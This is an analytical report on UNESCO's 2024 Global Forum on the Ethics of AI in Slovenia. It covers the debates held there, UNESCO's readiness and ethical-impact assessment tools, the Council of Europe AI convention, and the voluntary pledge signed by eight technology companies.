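# UNESCO's 2024 Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Kranj, Slovenia

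## What was the forum, who took part and what did they argue?

The Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a recurring conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Ministers, officials, researchers and company representatives meet there to discuss how countries can carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Slovenia hosted the second forum on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Brdo Congress Centre, near the town of Kranj, under the title "Changing the Landscape of AI Governance". More than 600 people from nearly 70 countries took part, according to the Slovenian Ministry of Digital Transformation's account of the first day, *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*.

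### UNESCO and the Recommendation

Governments founded UNESCO in 1945 to promote peace through cooperation in education, science and culture. Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, UNESCO's highest body. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), the Conference can adopt two kinds of text for its members. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation needs only a simple majority and no ratification. Members must submit either kind of text to their own competent authorities within a year and must report to UNESCO on what they have done about it. These duties are procedural, and UNESCO cannot make a government act on a recommendation because the Constitution bars it from intervening in essentially domestic matters.

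Some lawyers and campaigners would argue for a stronger obligation. In *UNESCO instruments*, the Right to Education Initiative holds that states are politically and morally obliged to implement UNESCO's recommendations on education, even though these are not legally binding. How much such an obligation matters depends on whether anyone checks that states meet it. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, told UN News (2021) that the organisation would ask its members to report regularly on their progress.

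The text itself, which UNESCO published as *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), runs to 141 paragraphs. It contains four values (human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies), ten principles such as proportionality, privacy and human oversight, and eleven areas of policy, from data and gender to health and labour. Much of it is general, but some provisions are quite specific:

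- Nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance.
- As a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.
- States should not give AI systems legal personality.
- People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights.
- Governments should set out a procedure by which public authorities assess the ethical impact of the AI they use.

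The text uses "should" throughout, and member states apply all of it "on a voluntary basis". They are also mostly responsible for monitoring. Each state evaluates its policies according to its own conditions and "may wish to consider" a national ethics commission or observatory. UNESCO committed to developing a questionnaire on national readiness and a procedure for assessing individual AI systems.

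Within days of the adoption, IPS pointed out in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for the surveillance that the text advises against. A government could vote for the text and keep its own surveillance systems running, so the unanimous vote is poor evidence that the adopting states agreed on much in practice.

All 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO adopted the Recommendation unanimously, as Computer Weekly reported in *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021). Some sources say 194 because they use a later membership total. The United States was not a member at the time of the vote. It rejoined in July 2023, and PBS then counted it as the 194th member. American officials at Kranj were therefore discussing a text on which their country had never voted. The membership total may soon change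 again, since the Chinese news site 环球网, in *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), lists UNESCO among the bodies that the United States has announced it will leave.

### From Prague to Kranj

The first Global Forum took place in Prague on 13 December 2022. Czechia hosted it under UNESCO's patronage while holding the presidency of the Council of the European Union, and the theme was inclusion, according to FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights. Inria Chile, a research centre whose director attended, described it as the first international ministerial meeting since the Recommendation's adoption. Slovenia hosted the next forum fourteen months later, a two-day programme also under UNESCO's patronage. Later forums were held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025* (2025), and in Riyadh in 2026.

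A notice that Media Rights Agenda published before the event, *Slovenia Hosts 2nd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described a plan in which governments would spend the first day comparing their experience of governing AI and experts would spend the second discussing particular problems. The forum more or less followed this plan. On Monday morning, officials from fifteen countries, including Senegal, Chile, Vietnam, the United States, Gabon and Romania, described how ready their institutions were for AI. A short presentation of UNESCO's planned online observatory of AI ethics took place after lunch, followed by the official opening.

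Luka Mesec, Slovenia's Deputy Prime Minister, said at the opening that AI had arrived virtually overnight and that people would decide how to deal with it. Azoulay called for urgent global cooperation so that people would take an active part rather than just watch. Marija Pejčinović Burić, Secretary General of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU), argued for a treaty. The audience also heard video greetings from Doreen Bogdan-Martin, Secretary General of the International Telecommunication Union, and Věra Jourová, the European Commission's Vice-President for Values and Transparency. Ministers then discussed regional approaches. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, moderated a session on whether countries could harmonise their AI rules worldwide. The day's last topic was using AI to protect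 the environment.

The forum held two debates on Tuesday morning, one on inclusive AI and one on whether "the system" needs re-engineering. Five afternoon panels covered business, the courts, women, digital platforms and civil society. Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, Slovenia's Minister for Digital Transformation, spoke at the close.

The most detailed written accounts of the debates come from the host government, and they paraphrase most speakers in a few sentences. This is enough to tell what each person proposed, but often not how they would have answered an objection. The summaries also record very little direct disagreement, so the conflicts described below are mostly between positions that the speakers may never have debated with each other.

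### Who should hold the data, and the power

Mariagrazia Squicciarini of UNESCO opened Tuesday's first debate by asking what the international community can do about unequal resources and private companies' earnings from collecting data. GOV.SI, the Slovenian government's website, reported three answers in *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle*.

Renata Mielli, of Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, argued for state sovereignty over data. She said that technological inequality is old, but that the large digital platforms have made it worse and sped up the concentration of resources in a few hands. She wanted countries to invest in data centres so that they keep control of their data, above all in health, education, research and security. That control would give a state an effective way to limit how much power and wealth builds up in private hands.

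Inma Martinez, of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group, made a similar complaint. She said companies had collected data for more than twenty years without regulation, and she saw no reason why a private company should collect data from a state-issued passport. But her remedy was different. She argued that universities cannot compete with private companies, so governments should invest enough for universities and research institutes to develop their own AI.

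Matjaž Gruden of the Council of Europe was wary of inventing new remedies for something people still understand poorly. He preferred to start with proven rules, such as the long-established limits on monopolistic practices, and apply them to AI. He added that states could not manage this alone and that citizens would need constant education about the technology.

A country could in principle do all three, but each addresses a different problem. Mielli is concerned with who controls the data, Martinez with who has the capacity to build AI, and Gruden with how firms behave in a market. Data centres and university laboratories need large, continuing budgets, which many of the poorer countries in this debate do not have. Competition law is cheaper, but a small country may have little leverage over a platform with its headquarters and most of its customers elsewhere.

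The main disagreement was between Mielli and the host. In her closing speech, Stojmenova Duh said that people own the data, "not governments or companies", and that AI models belong to everyone as a public good, according to *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge*, from Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Nele Leosk, Estonia's ambassador-at-large for digital affairs, had similarly said on Monday that everyone needs to know how others use their data and to consent to its re-use. If a patient owns her medical record and must agree to each new use of it, her government cannot simply treat the record as a national asset. Mielli's proposal, at least as GOV.SI reported it, protects citizens from companies but not from the state, which is a serious gap given which governments had voted for the Recommendation.

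Both sides can cite the Recommendation, so it does not settle the matter. UNESCO's members accept in one paragraph that states can regulate data generated in or passing through their territories, and agree in another that individuals should retain rights over their personal data, including the ability to access and erase it.

That afternoon, representatives of Telefónica, Microsoft, Mastercard, LG and other companies shared their experience and reaffirmed their commitment to ethical standards. Eight firms and industry bodies signed a pledge at the forum to apply the Recommendation. The ministry's account contains no reply from the companies to the morning's complaints about data and market power.

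### Whose needs AI serves

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AI is practically absent from the areas where humanity needs it most, such as reducing poverty, ending hunger and protecting water, because such work brings no large profits. This was probably too strong a claim about 2024, and GOV.SI mentions no figures to support it. His explanation is plausible, though, and if he is right, states would have to pay for certain uses of AI because no company ever will. Martinez, by contrast, wanted states to fund AI research as a counterweight to companies.

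He also proposed that each country develop its own generative AI, from its own data and in its own language. He compared this with UNESCO's approach to heritage, which treats every culture as unique and all of them together as a world heritage. But he thought that nobody can learn about a traditional culture by talking to a chatbot, and that AI is not a "digital Aristotle", though it can find plenty of material about Aristotle.

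This fits poorly with what the Slovenian speakers said. Samo Zorc, who coordinated the preparation of Slovenia's national AI programme, said in the next debate that nobody can be completely independent today and that countries must cooperate across cultural differences. Stojmenova Duh said that countries do not have to do everything themselves or start from scratch, and that they need global standards. A language with two million speakers has far less text to train on than Chinese or English, and fewer taxpayers to fund the work. Zeng's plan therefore suits large countries better than small ones. Small countries could build on models that others have made, but they would then be only partly independent.

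### How to regulate something that keeps changing

Huub Janssen, of the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, said that everyone wants a fair distribution of resources and AI that people can trust, but no one knows how to get there, and that the rapid development so far is "just the beginning". The Netherlands had responded by setting up a working group of many competent authorities, whose members were learning mainly by doing the work. "We don't know exactly where we are going," he said. Zorc agreed with the approach. He compared the moment with the arrival of the web thirty years earlier, which forced software developers to work faster and more flexibly, and he wanted policymakers to adopt similar habits.

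Janssen and Gruden differed on how new the problem is. If AI markets resemble older ones, a regulator can apply competition law now, but Janssen thought the regulator must first find out what the problem is. While the authorities learn, companies and governments keep deploying systems, and the people those systems harm have no settled rule to invoke. GOV.SI does not record Janssen discussing this drawback. Members of Tuesday's panel on the courts raised a similar concern, noting that AI systems are already in use around the world while proposals to regulate them are still evolving. They wanted judges to get urgent training in applying existing human rights law.

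Fadi Daou represented Globethics, an ethics organisation outside government, and presented a report on inclusive AI. According to Globethics' *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum* (2024), he challenged the emphasis on regulation and risk management. He argued that governance should mainly be about setting strategy and raising resources for responsible innovation, and he invited others to help secure investment for projects that use AI to narrow social gaps. He also found education underrepresented, both as a subject and as a sector, at a conference of the UN's education agency.

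Daou's criticism apparently had little effect on how the organisers remembered the event. UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an October release, describes the forum's emphasis on stronger national regulatory frameworks and institutions as a primary outcome. Despite his criticism, Daou praised both Stojmenova Duh and Ramos, and Globethics called the forum "a golden platform". Participants from outside government were on the programme, including on a final panel about why a few stakeholders should not decide AI policy by themselves. But the published accounts by attendees all come from guests and hosts, and none is an independent critique.

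### Gender

The panel on women and AI met under the name of Women4Ethics, a UNESCO platform. Its ten members included Ramos, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and Elena Estavillo of Mexico's Federal Telecommunications Institute. They agreed that women must take part in decisions about AI but emphasized different sources of bias.

Stojmenova Duh said that if developers collect data mainly about men, the resulting AI discriminates against a large part of the population. Estavillo traced the problem to historical discrimination and concluded that systems need fixing, not women. Jana Javornik of the University of Leeds connected the two explanations, arguing that AI absorbs the inequalities between people because people make it. A developer can correct an unbalanced dataset, but even a complete and accurate dataset about an unequal labour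 market will teach a model that women earn less and manage fewer people.

Javornik's point is also an argument against a remark Igor Papič, Slovenia's Minister of Higher Education, Science and Innovation, made when he opened the day. He suggested that people could talk about the ethics of those who use AI instead of an ethics of AI, since AI is a tool. An ethical recruiter can still pass over women if her software has learned from decades of biased hiring and she cannot see how it ranks the candidates. The people who build and buy the system must also bear responsibility, as they do under the Recommendation.

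### The binding alternative

In her speech, which the Council of Europe published as *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pejčinović Burić first described softer tools that her organisation already had, including guidelines on technology in elections and an ethical charter for AI in the courts. She then turned to a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which would bind the states that ratified it. All 46 member states were negotiating it with the EU and eleven other partners, and about 70 non-governmental organisations and private sector interests had contributed. She described it as "Made in Europe, but open to the world" and expected it to open for signature "this Spring".

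The Council of Europe adopted the treaty later than that, on 17 May 2024, as CAIDP reported in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). It opened for signature on 5 September, when justice ministers met in Vilnius, according to Radio Moldova's *Council of Europe opens AI treaty*. Jourová signed for the EU, and Pejčinović Burić told reporters she hoped ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. The first came twenty months later, when the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month after that (Council of Europe, 2026).

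In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only one ratification of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs all three member ratifications. Five of the eleven outside partners that Pejčinović Burić named at Kranj have signed: the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay. No EU country, including Slovenia, has signed in its own right. The EU has declared that, within its own competence, the convention will apply wherever the EU treaties do, which includes Slovenia.

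In late 2026 the convention does not yet bind any state, while 193 states formally support the voluntary Recommendation. If the convention came into force, its parties would owe each other legal duties and face a monitoring mechanism, which non-European parties must help pay for, according to a Council of Europe document. The Recommendation, by contrast, leaves states to evaluate themselves.

Even then, the convention would not fully resolve Mielli and Martinez's complaints about private companies, because parties must address the risks that private actors create but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures", without specifying them in its declaration.

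## How do UNESCO's two assessment tools work, and what did countries report?

The Recommendation leaves states to evaluate themselves, so UNESCO wrote two tools for the purpose and launched both at the Prague forum. A country uses the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to examine its own laws, institutions and society. A team buying or building an AI system uses the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) to check that system against the Recommendation.

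### The questionnaire for countries

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) begins with five general questions. A country has to say whether it plans to carry out the Recommendation, which sectors it has singled out for government action, which ministries are responsible for AI and what makes regulation difficult. It also has to say whether it tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The remaining questions cover five dimensions:

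- Legal: AI strategy and regulation, data protection, data sharing, procurement, freedom of information, due process, online safety and the digital skills of civil servants.
- Social and cultural: gaps in internet use between men and women and between town and country, public trust, environmental policy, health, heritage, and whether there is data to train AI in the country's languages.
- Scientific and educational: research spending, publications, patents, and courses in AI and its ethics.
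- Economic: AI skills, job vacancies, and what companies spend on AI services.
- Technical: electricity, internet coverage, data centres and the quality of official statistics.

Some items call for a number. UNESCO can fill in many of these beforehand from public databases, and where a database omits a country, the national team may use local figures even if they are not fully comparable. Other items call for a written answer, usually to a main question and then to follow-ups. On data protection, for example, the team first names the country's law or says whether one is being prepared. It then answers whether anyone has assessed how well the law works, whether people can delete their data, whether health records have special rules, and how the authorities enforce the law. A national AI strategy gets ten follow-ups, including whether it has a budget and a body in charge. The follow-ups are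 probably the most useful part of the RAM, because they require a government to disclose problems such as an unfunded strategy.

Some of the numerical indicators are less convincing. One is the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" per capita. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, gives that title to its best competitors. In a small country, one person moving abroad could change the figure a lot, and it is weak evidence of whether the state can protect anyone from a faulty system.

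The RAM also has a serious gap. It has no question about whether the state carries out mass surveillance or social scoring, both of which the Recommendation advises against. The closest is a general question about profiling in public services. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens could complete the questionnaire truthfully without mentioning it.

### Who fills it in, and what comes out

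The process starts when UNESCO selects a country in consultation with its field offices, or when a government asks for an assessment. UNESCO then seeks high-level political support and sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes a UNESCO specialist, officials from several ministries, academics, and representatives of civil society and business. An outside consultant or research organisation coordinates the work and writes up the results. If the budget is tight, one consultant may cover several countries.

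UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, where everyone agrees on a timetable. A workshop halfway through deals with missing data, and UNESCO may go back to senior officials for it. At a final workshop, the team shows a draft to a wider group and discusses whether to adopt the EIA. UNESCO then publishes the report on its online Observatory.

The report describes where the country stands on each dimension and includes a roadmap naming the institutions the country should build or strengthen. The first section of UNESCO's 57-page *Chile* (2023) is based on the questionnaire and gives an overview of the country's laws, institutions and social conditions.

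UNESCO states that the RAM's aim "is not to rank countries against each other", although it leaves room for comparisons on specific topics. The methodology has no formula for combining the answers into an overall score. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) likewise classes the RAM as a diagnostic process rather than a fixed rubric for comparing policies. The RAM also imposes no duties. UNESCO offers it to "interested" states, the roadmap only suggests a path, and countries can choose whether to request a reassessment later.

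### The procedure for a single system

UNESCO wrote the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (EIA, 2023) mainly for officials who buy AI for the government, since procurement is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. Companies can use it too. The EIA has two parts.

In the first part, the team describes the system, the problem it should solve, and whether people can opt out of its output or challenge it. The team must then justify using AI and say whether it considered a simpler model or a method without algorithms. It also checks whether the system is meant for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out, and whether someone else could adapt it for either. The team then considers whether the effects could be irreversible or affect fundamental rights. Finally, it records who makes the final decisions on the project and plans how to consult the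 people affected, including those with the least power to influence the design.

The second part has seven headings: safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness. Under each, the team first answers questions about safeguards. Under fairness, for example, the team says whether the system is less accurate for some groups than for others. Under human oversight, it says who can override a decision, and under transparency and accountability, it says whether people know that AI influenced a decision about them and whether they can appeal.

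The team then lists possible benefits and harms. It rates each harm on four counts:

- Gravity, from "moderate/minor" through "serious" and "critical" to "catastrophic".
- Scope, meaning who suffers the harm and for how long.
- Remediability, meaning how easily the victims could get back to where they were before.
- Likelihood, from low to very high.

Severity depends on gravity, scope and remediability, but UNESCO provides no formula for combining them. For each harm, the team explains how much existing safeguards help, what else it will do, and which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately.

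No one can answer all of the EIA's questions alone. In one of UNESCO's examples, an agency buys a system before knowing what it will look like. The agency can explain its aim and why it wants AI, while bidders answer most of the other questions in their tenders, and the agency can consider those answers when choosing a supplier. In another example, the agency supplies its own images for an image recognition system, so it can complete most of the privacy section itself. The team should start the EIA at the design stage, use it again when drafting the contract, and return to it regularly once the system is running.

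A team that plans a prohibited use, or cannot show that AI is a proportionate choice, is not supposed to continue to the second part of the EIA. Problems found later should lead to a new design or stricter contract terms. However, the EIA has no pass mark, and UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the result but does not require anyone to send it to a regulator. UNESCO concedes that the ratings reflect "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". Unless national law adds an outside check, the people who want to buy a system also decide whether it is good enough.

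### An illustration: people who do not claim their benefits

Shortly after the forum, Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, described a model that her country's social benefits agency had built, according to UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers* (2024). The model predicts which people are least likely to ask for benefits they are entitled to, and the agency then sends someone to visit them and explain. She called it "a beautiful example" of technology that improves the public sector without removing human contact.

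Etcheverry did not mention an EIA of this model. The following hypothetical example shows how one might go and includes details she did not give.

The aim is easy to state and few people would object to it, but the question about alternatives is harder. The team would have to explain in writing why the agency, if it knows that people are entitled to a benefit, doesn't simply pay them or write to everyone who is eligible. There may be good reasons. The law might require an application, the records might be out of date, or letters might not reach the people who need the money most. If the team had no answer, it should not go on.

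The model scores people on how they will probably behave, though this is not social scoring in the usual sense, because people with high scores get help. The team still has to consider what others might do with the results. For example, fraud investigators might want a list of poor households that avoid contact with the state.

Under fairness, the team would need to look at two kinds of mistake. If the model wrongly flags someone who would have claimed anyway, a visitor wastes an hour. If it misses someone who will never claim, that person goes without money and probably won't complain about missing a benefit they have never heard of. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference, so the team should instead check how often the model misses people in each group, especially those who rarely appear in official records.

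Human oversight has the same weakness. A visitor can correct a wrong prediction at the door, but the human contact that Etcheverry praised doesn't reach people the model left off the list.

The team might then enter two harms in its tables:

| Possible harm | Gravity | Who suffers | Remediability | Likelihood | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model misses a household in need | Serious | The household and its dependants | Low, unless the agency can pay arrears | High | Visit some households at random; accept referrals from local services |
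| Another authority uses the list to investigate people | Critical | Everyone on the list | Low, because lost trust is hard to win back | Depends on the law | Ban sharing; stop the system if it happens |

Without the random visits, the agency would have little idea how many people it misses. With these changes, the model would probably do well in the assessment. UNESCO's definitions do not settle how serious the first harm is. Another team could reasonably rate it as minor if the agency has not cut its other outreach, since a missed household would then be no worse off than before the model existed.

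### What the countries reported at Kranj

Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation lists nine countries on the first panel about readiness: Senegal, Chile, Vietnam, Jamaica, Oman, the United States, Estonia, Greece and Mexico. The second panel had Gabon, Uruguay, the Dominican Republic, Lithuania, Romania, the Maldives and Mexico again.

The ministry recorded fairly modest practices. Dana Morris Dixon, from the office of Jamaica's prime minister, said that three members of her country's working body on AI were under 30. Romania had an AI adviser in the prime minister's office who was also available to companies. The ministry saw this as a link between the state and business and a good way to detect citizens' needs. Such an adviser will hear a great deal from companies, but it is less clear how citizens reach the adviser. Nele Leosk called for consent to data re-use, but the ministry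 does not describe how Estonia obtains it. Seth Center, an American envoy for emerging technologies, recommended the attitude of basketball players, who have little time and must move and learn quickly.

We can learn little about readiness from this, because the ministry's summary does not include any country's answer to a RAM question or any gap that an assessment found.

UNESCO (2025) later submitted more specific findings to a UN commission on science and technology. In Chile, the assessment found poor coordination between ministries on data, no policies connecting AI with the environment, and little information about how technology affects children, women and sexual minorities. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, against a global average of roughly 44%. Indonesia was spending 0.2% of its GDP on research and development. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had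 an internet connection, compared with 44% in urban areas, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

Many of these numbers resemble items that the RAM takes from existing databases, so a government could have found them without a year of workshops. The Chilean findings better show the method's value, because getting them required asking the ministries. UNESCO also reports that farming and environmental models trained on data from urban, French-speaking parts of Senegal did not work well elsewhere. That result would be important, but UNESCO doesn't name the models or give any test figures.

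Chile's report led to many recommendations, including prioritising data protection and cybersecurity laws, AI strategies for municipalities, retraining for workers and a specialised body to oversee AI policy, according to indicelatam.cl.

### How many countries have done it?

During the forum, Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation said that around 50 countries were already taking part in the RAM and that another 150 would join in the near future. That would total about 200 countries, more than UNESCO's 194 members at the time. The ministry may have meant that all of the remaining members, about 144 countries, would eventually join, but this was at most an aspiration.

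Even the figure of 50 may have included planned assessments. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* reports that UNESCO announced support for more than 50 countries when it published the methodology in 2023. The total has grown, but far more slowly than the Slovenian forecast implied. UNESCO's notice for the Bangkok forum in June 2025, *The 3rd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions deployment in over 60 countries. By November 2025 the RAM was "currently being implemented in over 70 countries", according to UNESCO. This appears to be the latest published total as of late 2026, and it represents a little over a third of UNESCO's members.

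"Being implemented" covers everything from a launch event to a finished report. Several countries have reached the end:

- Bangladesh's report appeared in November 2025, as UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).
- India's followed at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
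- UNESCO has presented a report on El Salvador too.

Other countries have only begun their assessments. Kazakhstan launched its own in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes an event at which a committee took on the task of guiding the work there.

According to UNESCO, projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation cover 15 countries, projects funded by Japan cover 24, and the European Commission is supporting pilots of both tools in 18. That adds up to 57 if no country appears twice, so the total of "over 70" is plausible as a count of assessments begun, but it can't be a count of reports because some of those projects were still under way.

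UNESCO's headline totals do not separate completed assessments from those still in progress, which makes them less clear than the UN Development Programme's count for its own, separate readiness tool. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports 26 completed assessments and 10 in progress.

### Have the assessments changed anything?

No independent study appears to have tested whether the RAM changed a country's laws or policies. Such a study would be difficult because governments that volunteer for an assessment are probably already working on AI, so some would have passed new rules anyway.

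Etcheverry told UN News that the Recommendation had "really helped us to develop critical thinking about AI". She said Chile's government had issued instructions on responsible AI and hoped to send a bill to Congress in March 2024. But Chile already had expert research centres and a national AI policy, which the assessment was meant to help update. Her testimony is some evidence that UNESCO's work was useful to the people drafting the rules, but we can't tell from it which rules Chile would have lacked without that work.

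There is even less evidence about the EIA. UNESCO's description of the pilots in 18 countries does not name any system that has gone through the procedure.

*Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024), a paper by researchers outside UNESCO, examined Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola and concluded that current readiness assessments fail to capture how ready African states are. It recommended more qualitative analysis of countries' strategies and governance. The RAM's written questions partly address this, but its counts of patents and competition winners are open to the same criticism.

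A more basic worry is that governments have an incentive to flatter themselves. UNESCO prepared El Salvador's report with the country's AI agency, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* relays the report's praise for the country's "strong legal structures". The praise may be deserved, but readers can't easily tell, because the agency responsible for AI policy helped assess it.

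UNESCO's answer is mostly in how the process is designed. An independent consultant leads the work, people from outside government sit on the national team, and UNESCO publishes the result. In India, a law firm was the implementing partner and more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society took part in consultations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). UNESCO also points to peer review of the reports at the Bangkok forum and says it is refining the methodology.

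These safeguards help against invented answers, because a professor or campaigner on the team can object, but they are weaker against omissions. UNESCO needs the government's support to start and often its help to get data, so it has little leverage over a ministry that would rather not discuss a subject. Outsiders on the team may also never get to raise surveillance if the questionnaire has no question about it.

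Speed is also a difficulty. UNESCO worked on the Chilean assessment for about a year, and the 2023 questionnaire has no question about generative AI. Natalia González of UNESCO told indicelatam.cl that countries would need to review their strategies periodically because the technology changes quickly. At the Riyadh forum in September 2026, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, was still warning that governance "struggles to keep pace", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

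## What did the forum produce, and what became of it?

Governments and public agencies fill in UNESCO's two tools, but private companies build most AI systems. At Kranj, UNESCO obtained a written commitment from eight companies and industry bodies. It also opened the Observatory, a website for country assessments and research, and launched a pool of advisers called AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. The governments do not appear to have negotiated a declaration, since neither UNESCO nor the Slovenian hosts announced one. Two days would probably have been too short to agree on a substantive one, given how far the speakers differed on who should control data.

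### The company pledge

The signatories were Microsoft, Salesforce, Mastercard, Lenovo, LG AI Research, the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, the mobile operators' lobby GSMA, and INNIT, a Silicon Valley food technology company. Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) dates the signing to Monday, the opening day, while the Slovenian press agency STA's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024) dates it to Tuesday.

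The letter is two pages long. The fullest account of it is Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics*. The companies welcomed the Recommendation's values and principles and acknowledged a long list of risks, from disinformation and fraud to discrimination and the loss of authors' copyright. They then agreed on four main points:

- Human rights: everyone who designs, develops, buys, sells or uses AI has a duty to respect them, and this includes businesses.
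- Due diligence: companies must look for the harm their AI does and take timely measures to prevent, reduce or remedy it, "in line with domestic legislation".
- Testing before release: this is essential but not sufficient.
- Risk assessment after deployment: companies need to keep assessing and reducing risks once people are using a system.

The point about deployment is the most useful of these. The signatories explained that updates, further training and new uses can all change what a system does. If a company tests a model in January and retrains it in March, its test results are for the earlier version.

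According to UNESCO's press release *AI Ethics*, the agreement "compels the companies to fully play their role in guaranteeing human rights". UN News' *World News in Brief* shortened this to compelling companies "to fully guarantee human rights", a far bigger promise.

The letter does not compel the companies to do anything in either version. The published accounts of it mention no duty to report, no monitor and no penalty. The only specific undertaking that Media Rights Agenda describes is to collaborate with UNESCO on ethical AI. Elsewhere the companies mostly recognise, welcome or note things. They could also read the phrase about domestic legislation as a promise to do what the law already requires, and in 2024 the law in many countries required little.

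A voluntary pledge can still have some effect. Employees, customers and investors can quote it back at a company, and some countries punish firms for misleading public statements. But someone would first have to show that the company had broken the pledge, and vague terms like "timely" make that hard.

UNESCO also said that companies had never before engaged with the United Nations in this area. The same press release describes a business council on AI ethics that UNESCO had already set up, chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica, so the pledge continued an existing relationship for at least two of the eight firms.

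UNESCO presented the pledge as a commitment from "global tech companies", but most of the firms at the frontier of AI were missing. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not sign. Among the signatories, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and LG AI Research builds its own large models, but several of the others mainly use AI or build it into other products. Their signatures still have some value because the pledge also covers buying and using AI, and a payment company's fraud model can wrongly block someone's card.

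### What signing meant for Microsoft

UN News asked Mary Snapp, Microsoft's Vice President of Strategic AI Initiatives, what the agreement meant in practice. She replied that the company had created an office of responsible AI in 2019, staffed by technologists, sociologists, anthropologists and other academics. Microsoft also did "red teaming", in which testers try to make an AI system do harmful things so that the company can prevent them.

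This was sensible work, but Microsoft had set up the office two years before the Recommendation existed and almost five years before the pledge. Snapp did not name anything the company would start, stop or change because it had signed. She said Microsoft was working with UNESCO because it wanted to share the same principles with its competitors, even if it would not necessarily share how its technology works. If one company tests carefully and its rivals do not, it bears a cost that they avoid. A common standard would help, but only if the main competitors adopted it, and they had not signed the pledge.

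Snapp also conceded that the industry had perhaps not addressed the problems of social media early enough, and she saw AI as a chance to do better. But social media companies had principles too, so that history could equally be an argument for binding rules.

### Did more firms sign, and did anyone check?

Azoulay called on all technology companies to follow the first eight signatories, but no others appear to have signed by late 2026. Companies still attended the next forum in Bangkok, including SAP, Microsoft and Salesforce, according to The Thaiger's *UNESCO*.

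No one appears to have published a check on whether the eight kept their promises, either. The closest thing is a broader voluntary disclosure scheme that UNESCO announced in October 2024 with the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charitable arm. It encourages companies to share how they comply with the Recommendation. The first results came out in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which draws on 100,000 data points from almost 3,000 companies. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains that the project team took the data from public disclosures and companies' survey answers.

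Only a small percentage of the companies reported assessing the effects of their AI on human rights or ethics, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*. Most concentrated on privacy and legal compliance. Very few disclosed an outside ethics board or a third-party audit.

A study like this measures what companies publish. Some firms may keep their assessments private, while others may describe a thorough process that hardly exists. The sample is also far wider than the group that signed at Kranj, so we can't infer that Telefónica or Mastercard did badly. It does show that most companies still could not demonstrate the due diligence in the pledge two years later. The Thomson Reuters Foundation shares the data with investors, who can at least ask about the gaps. Investors have more leverage over a company than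 UNESCO does, although they will mostly care about risks to their own money.

### The companies that help design the assessment

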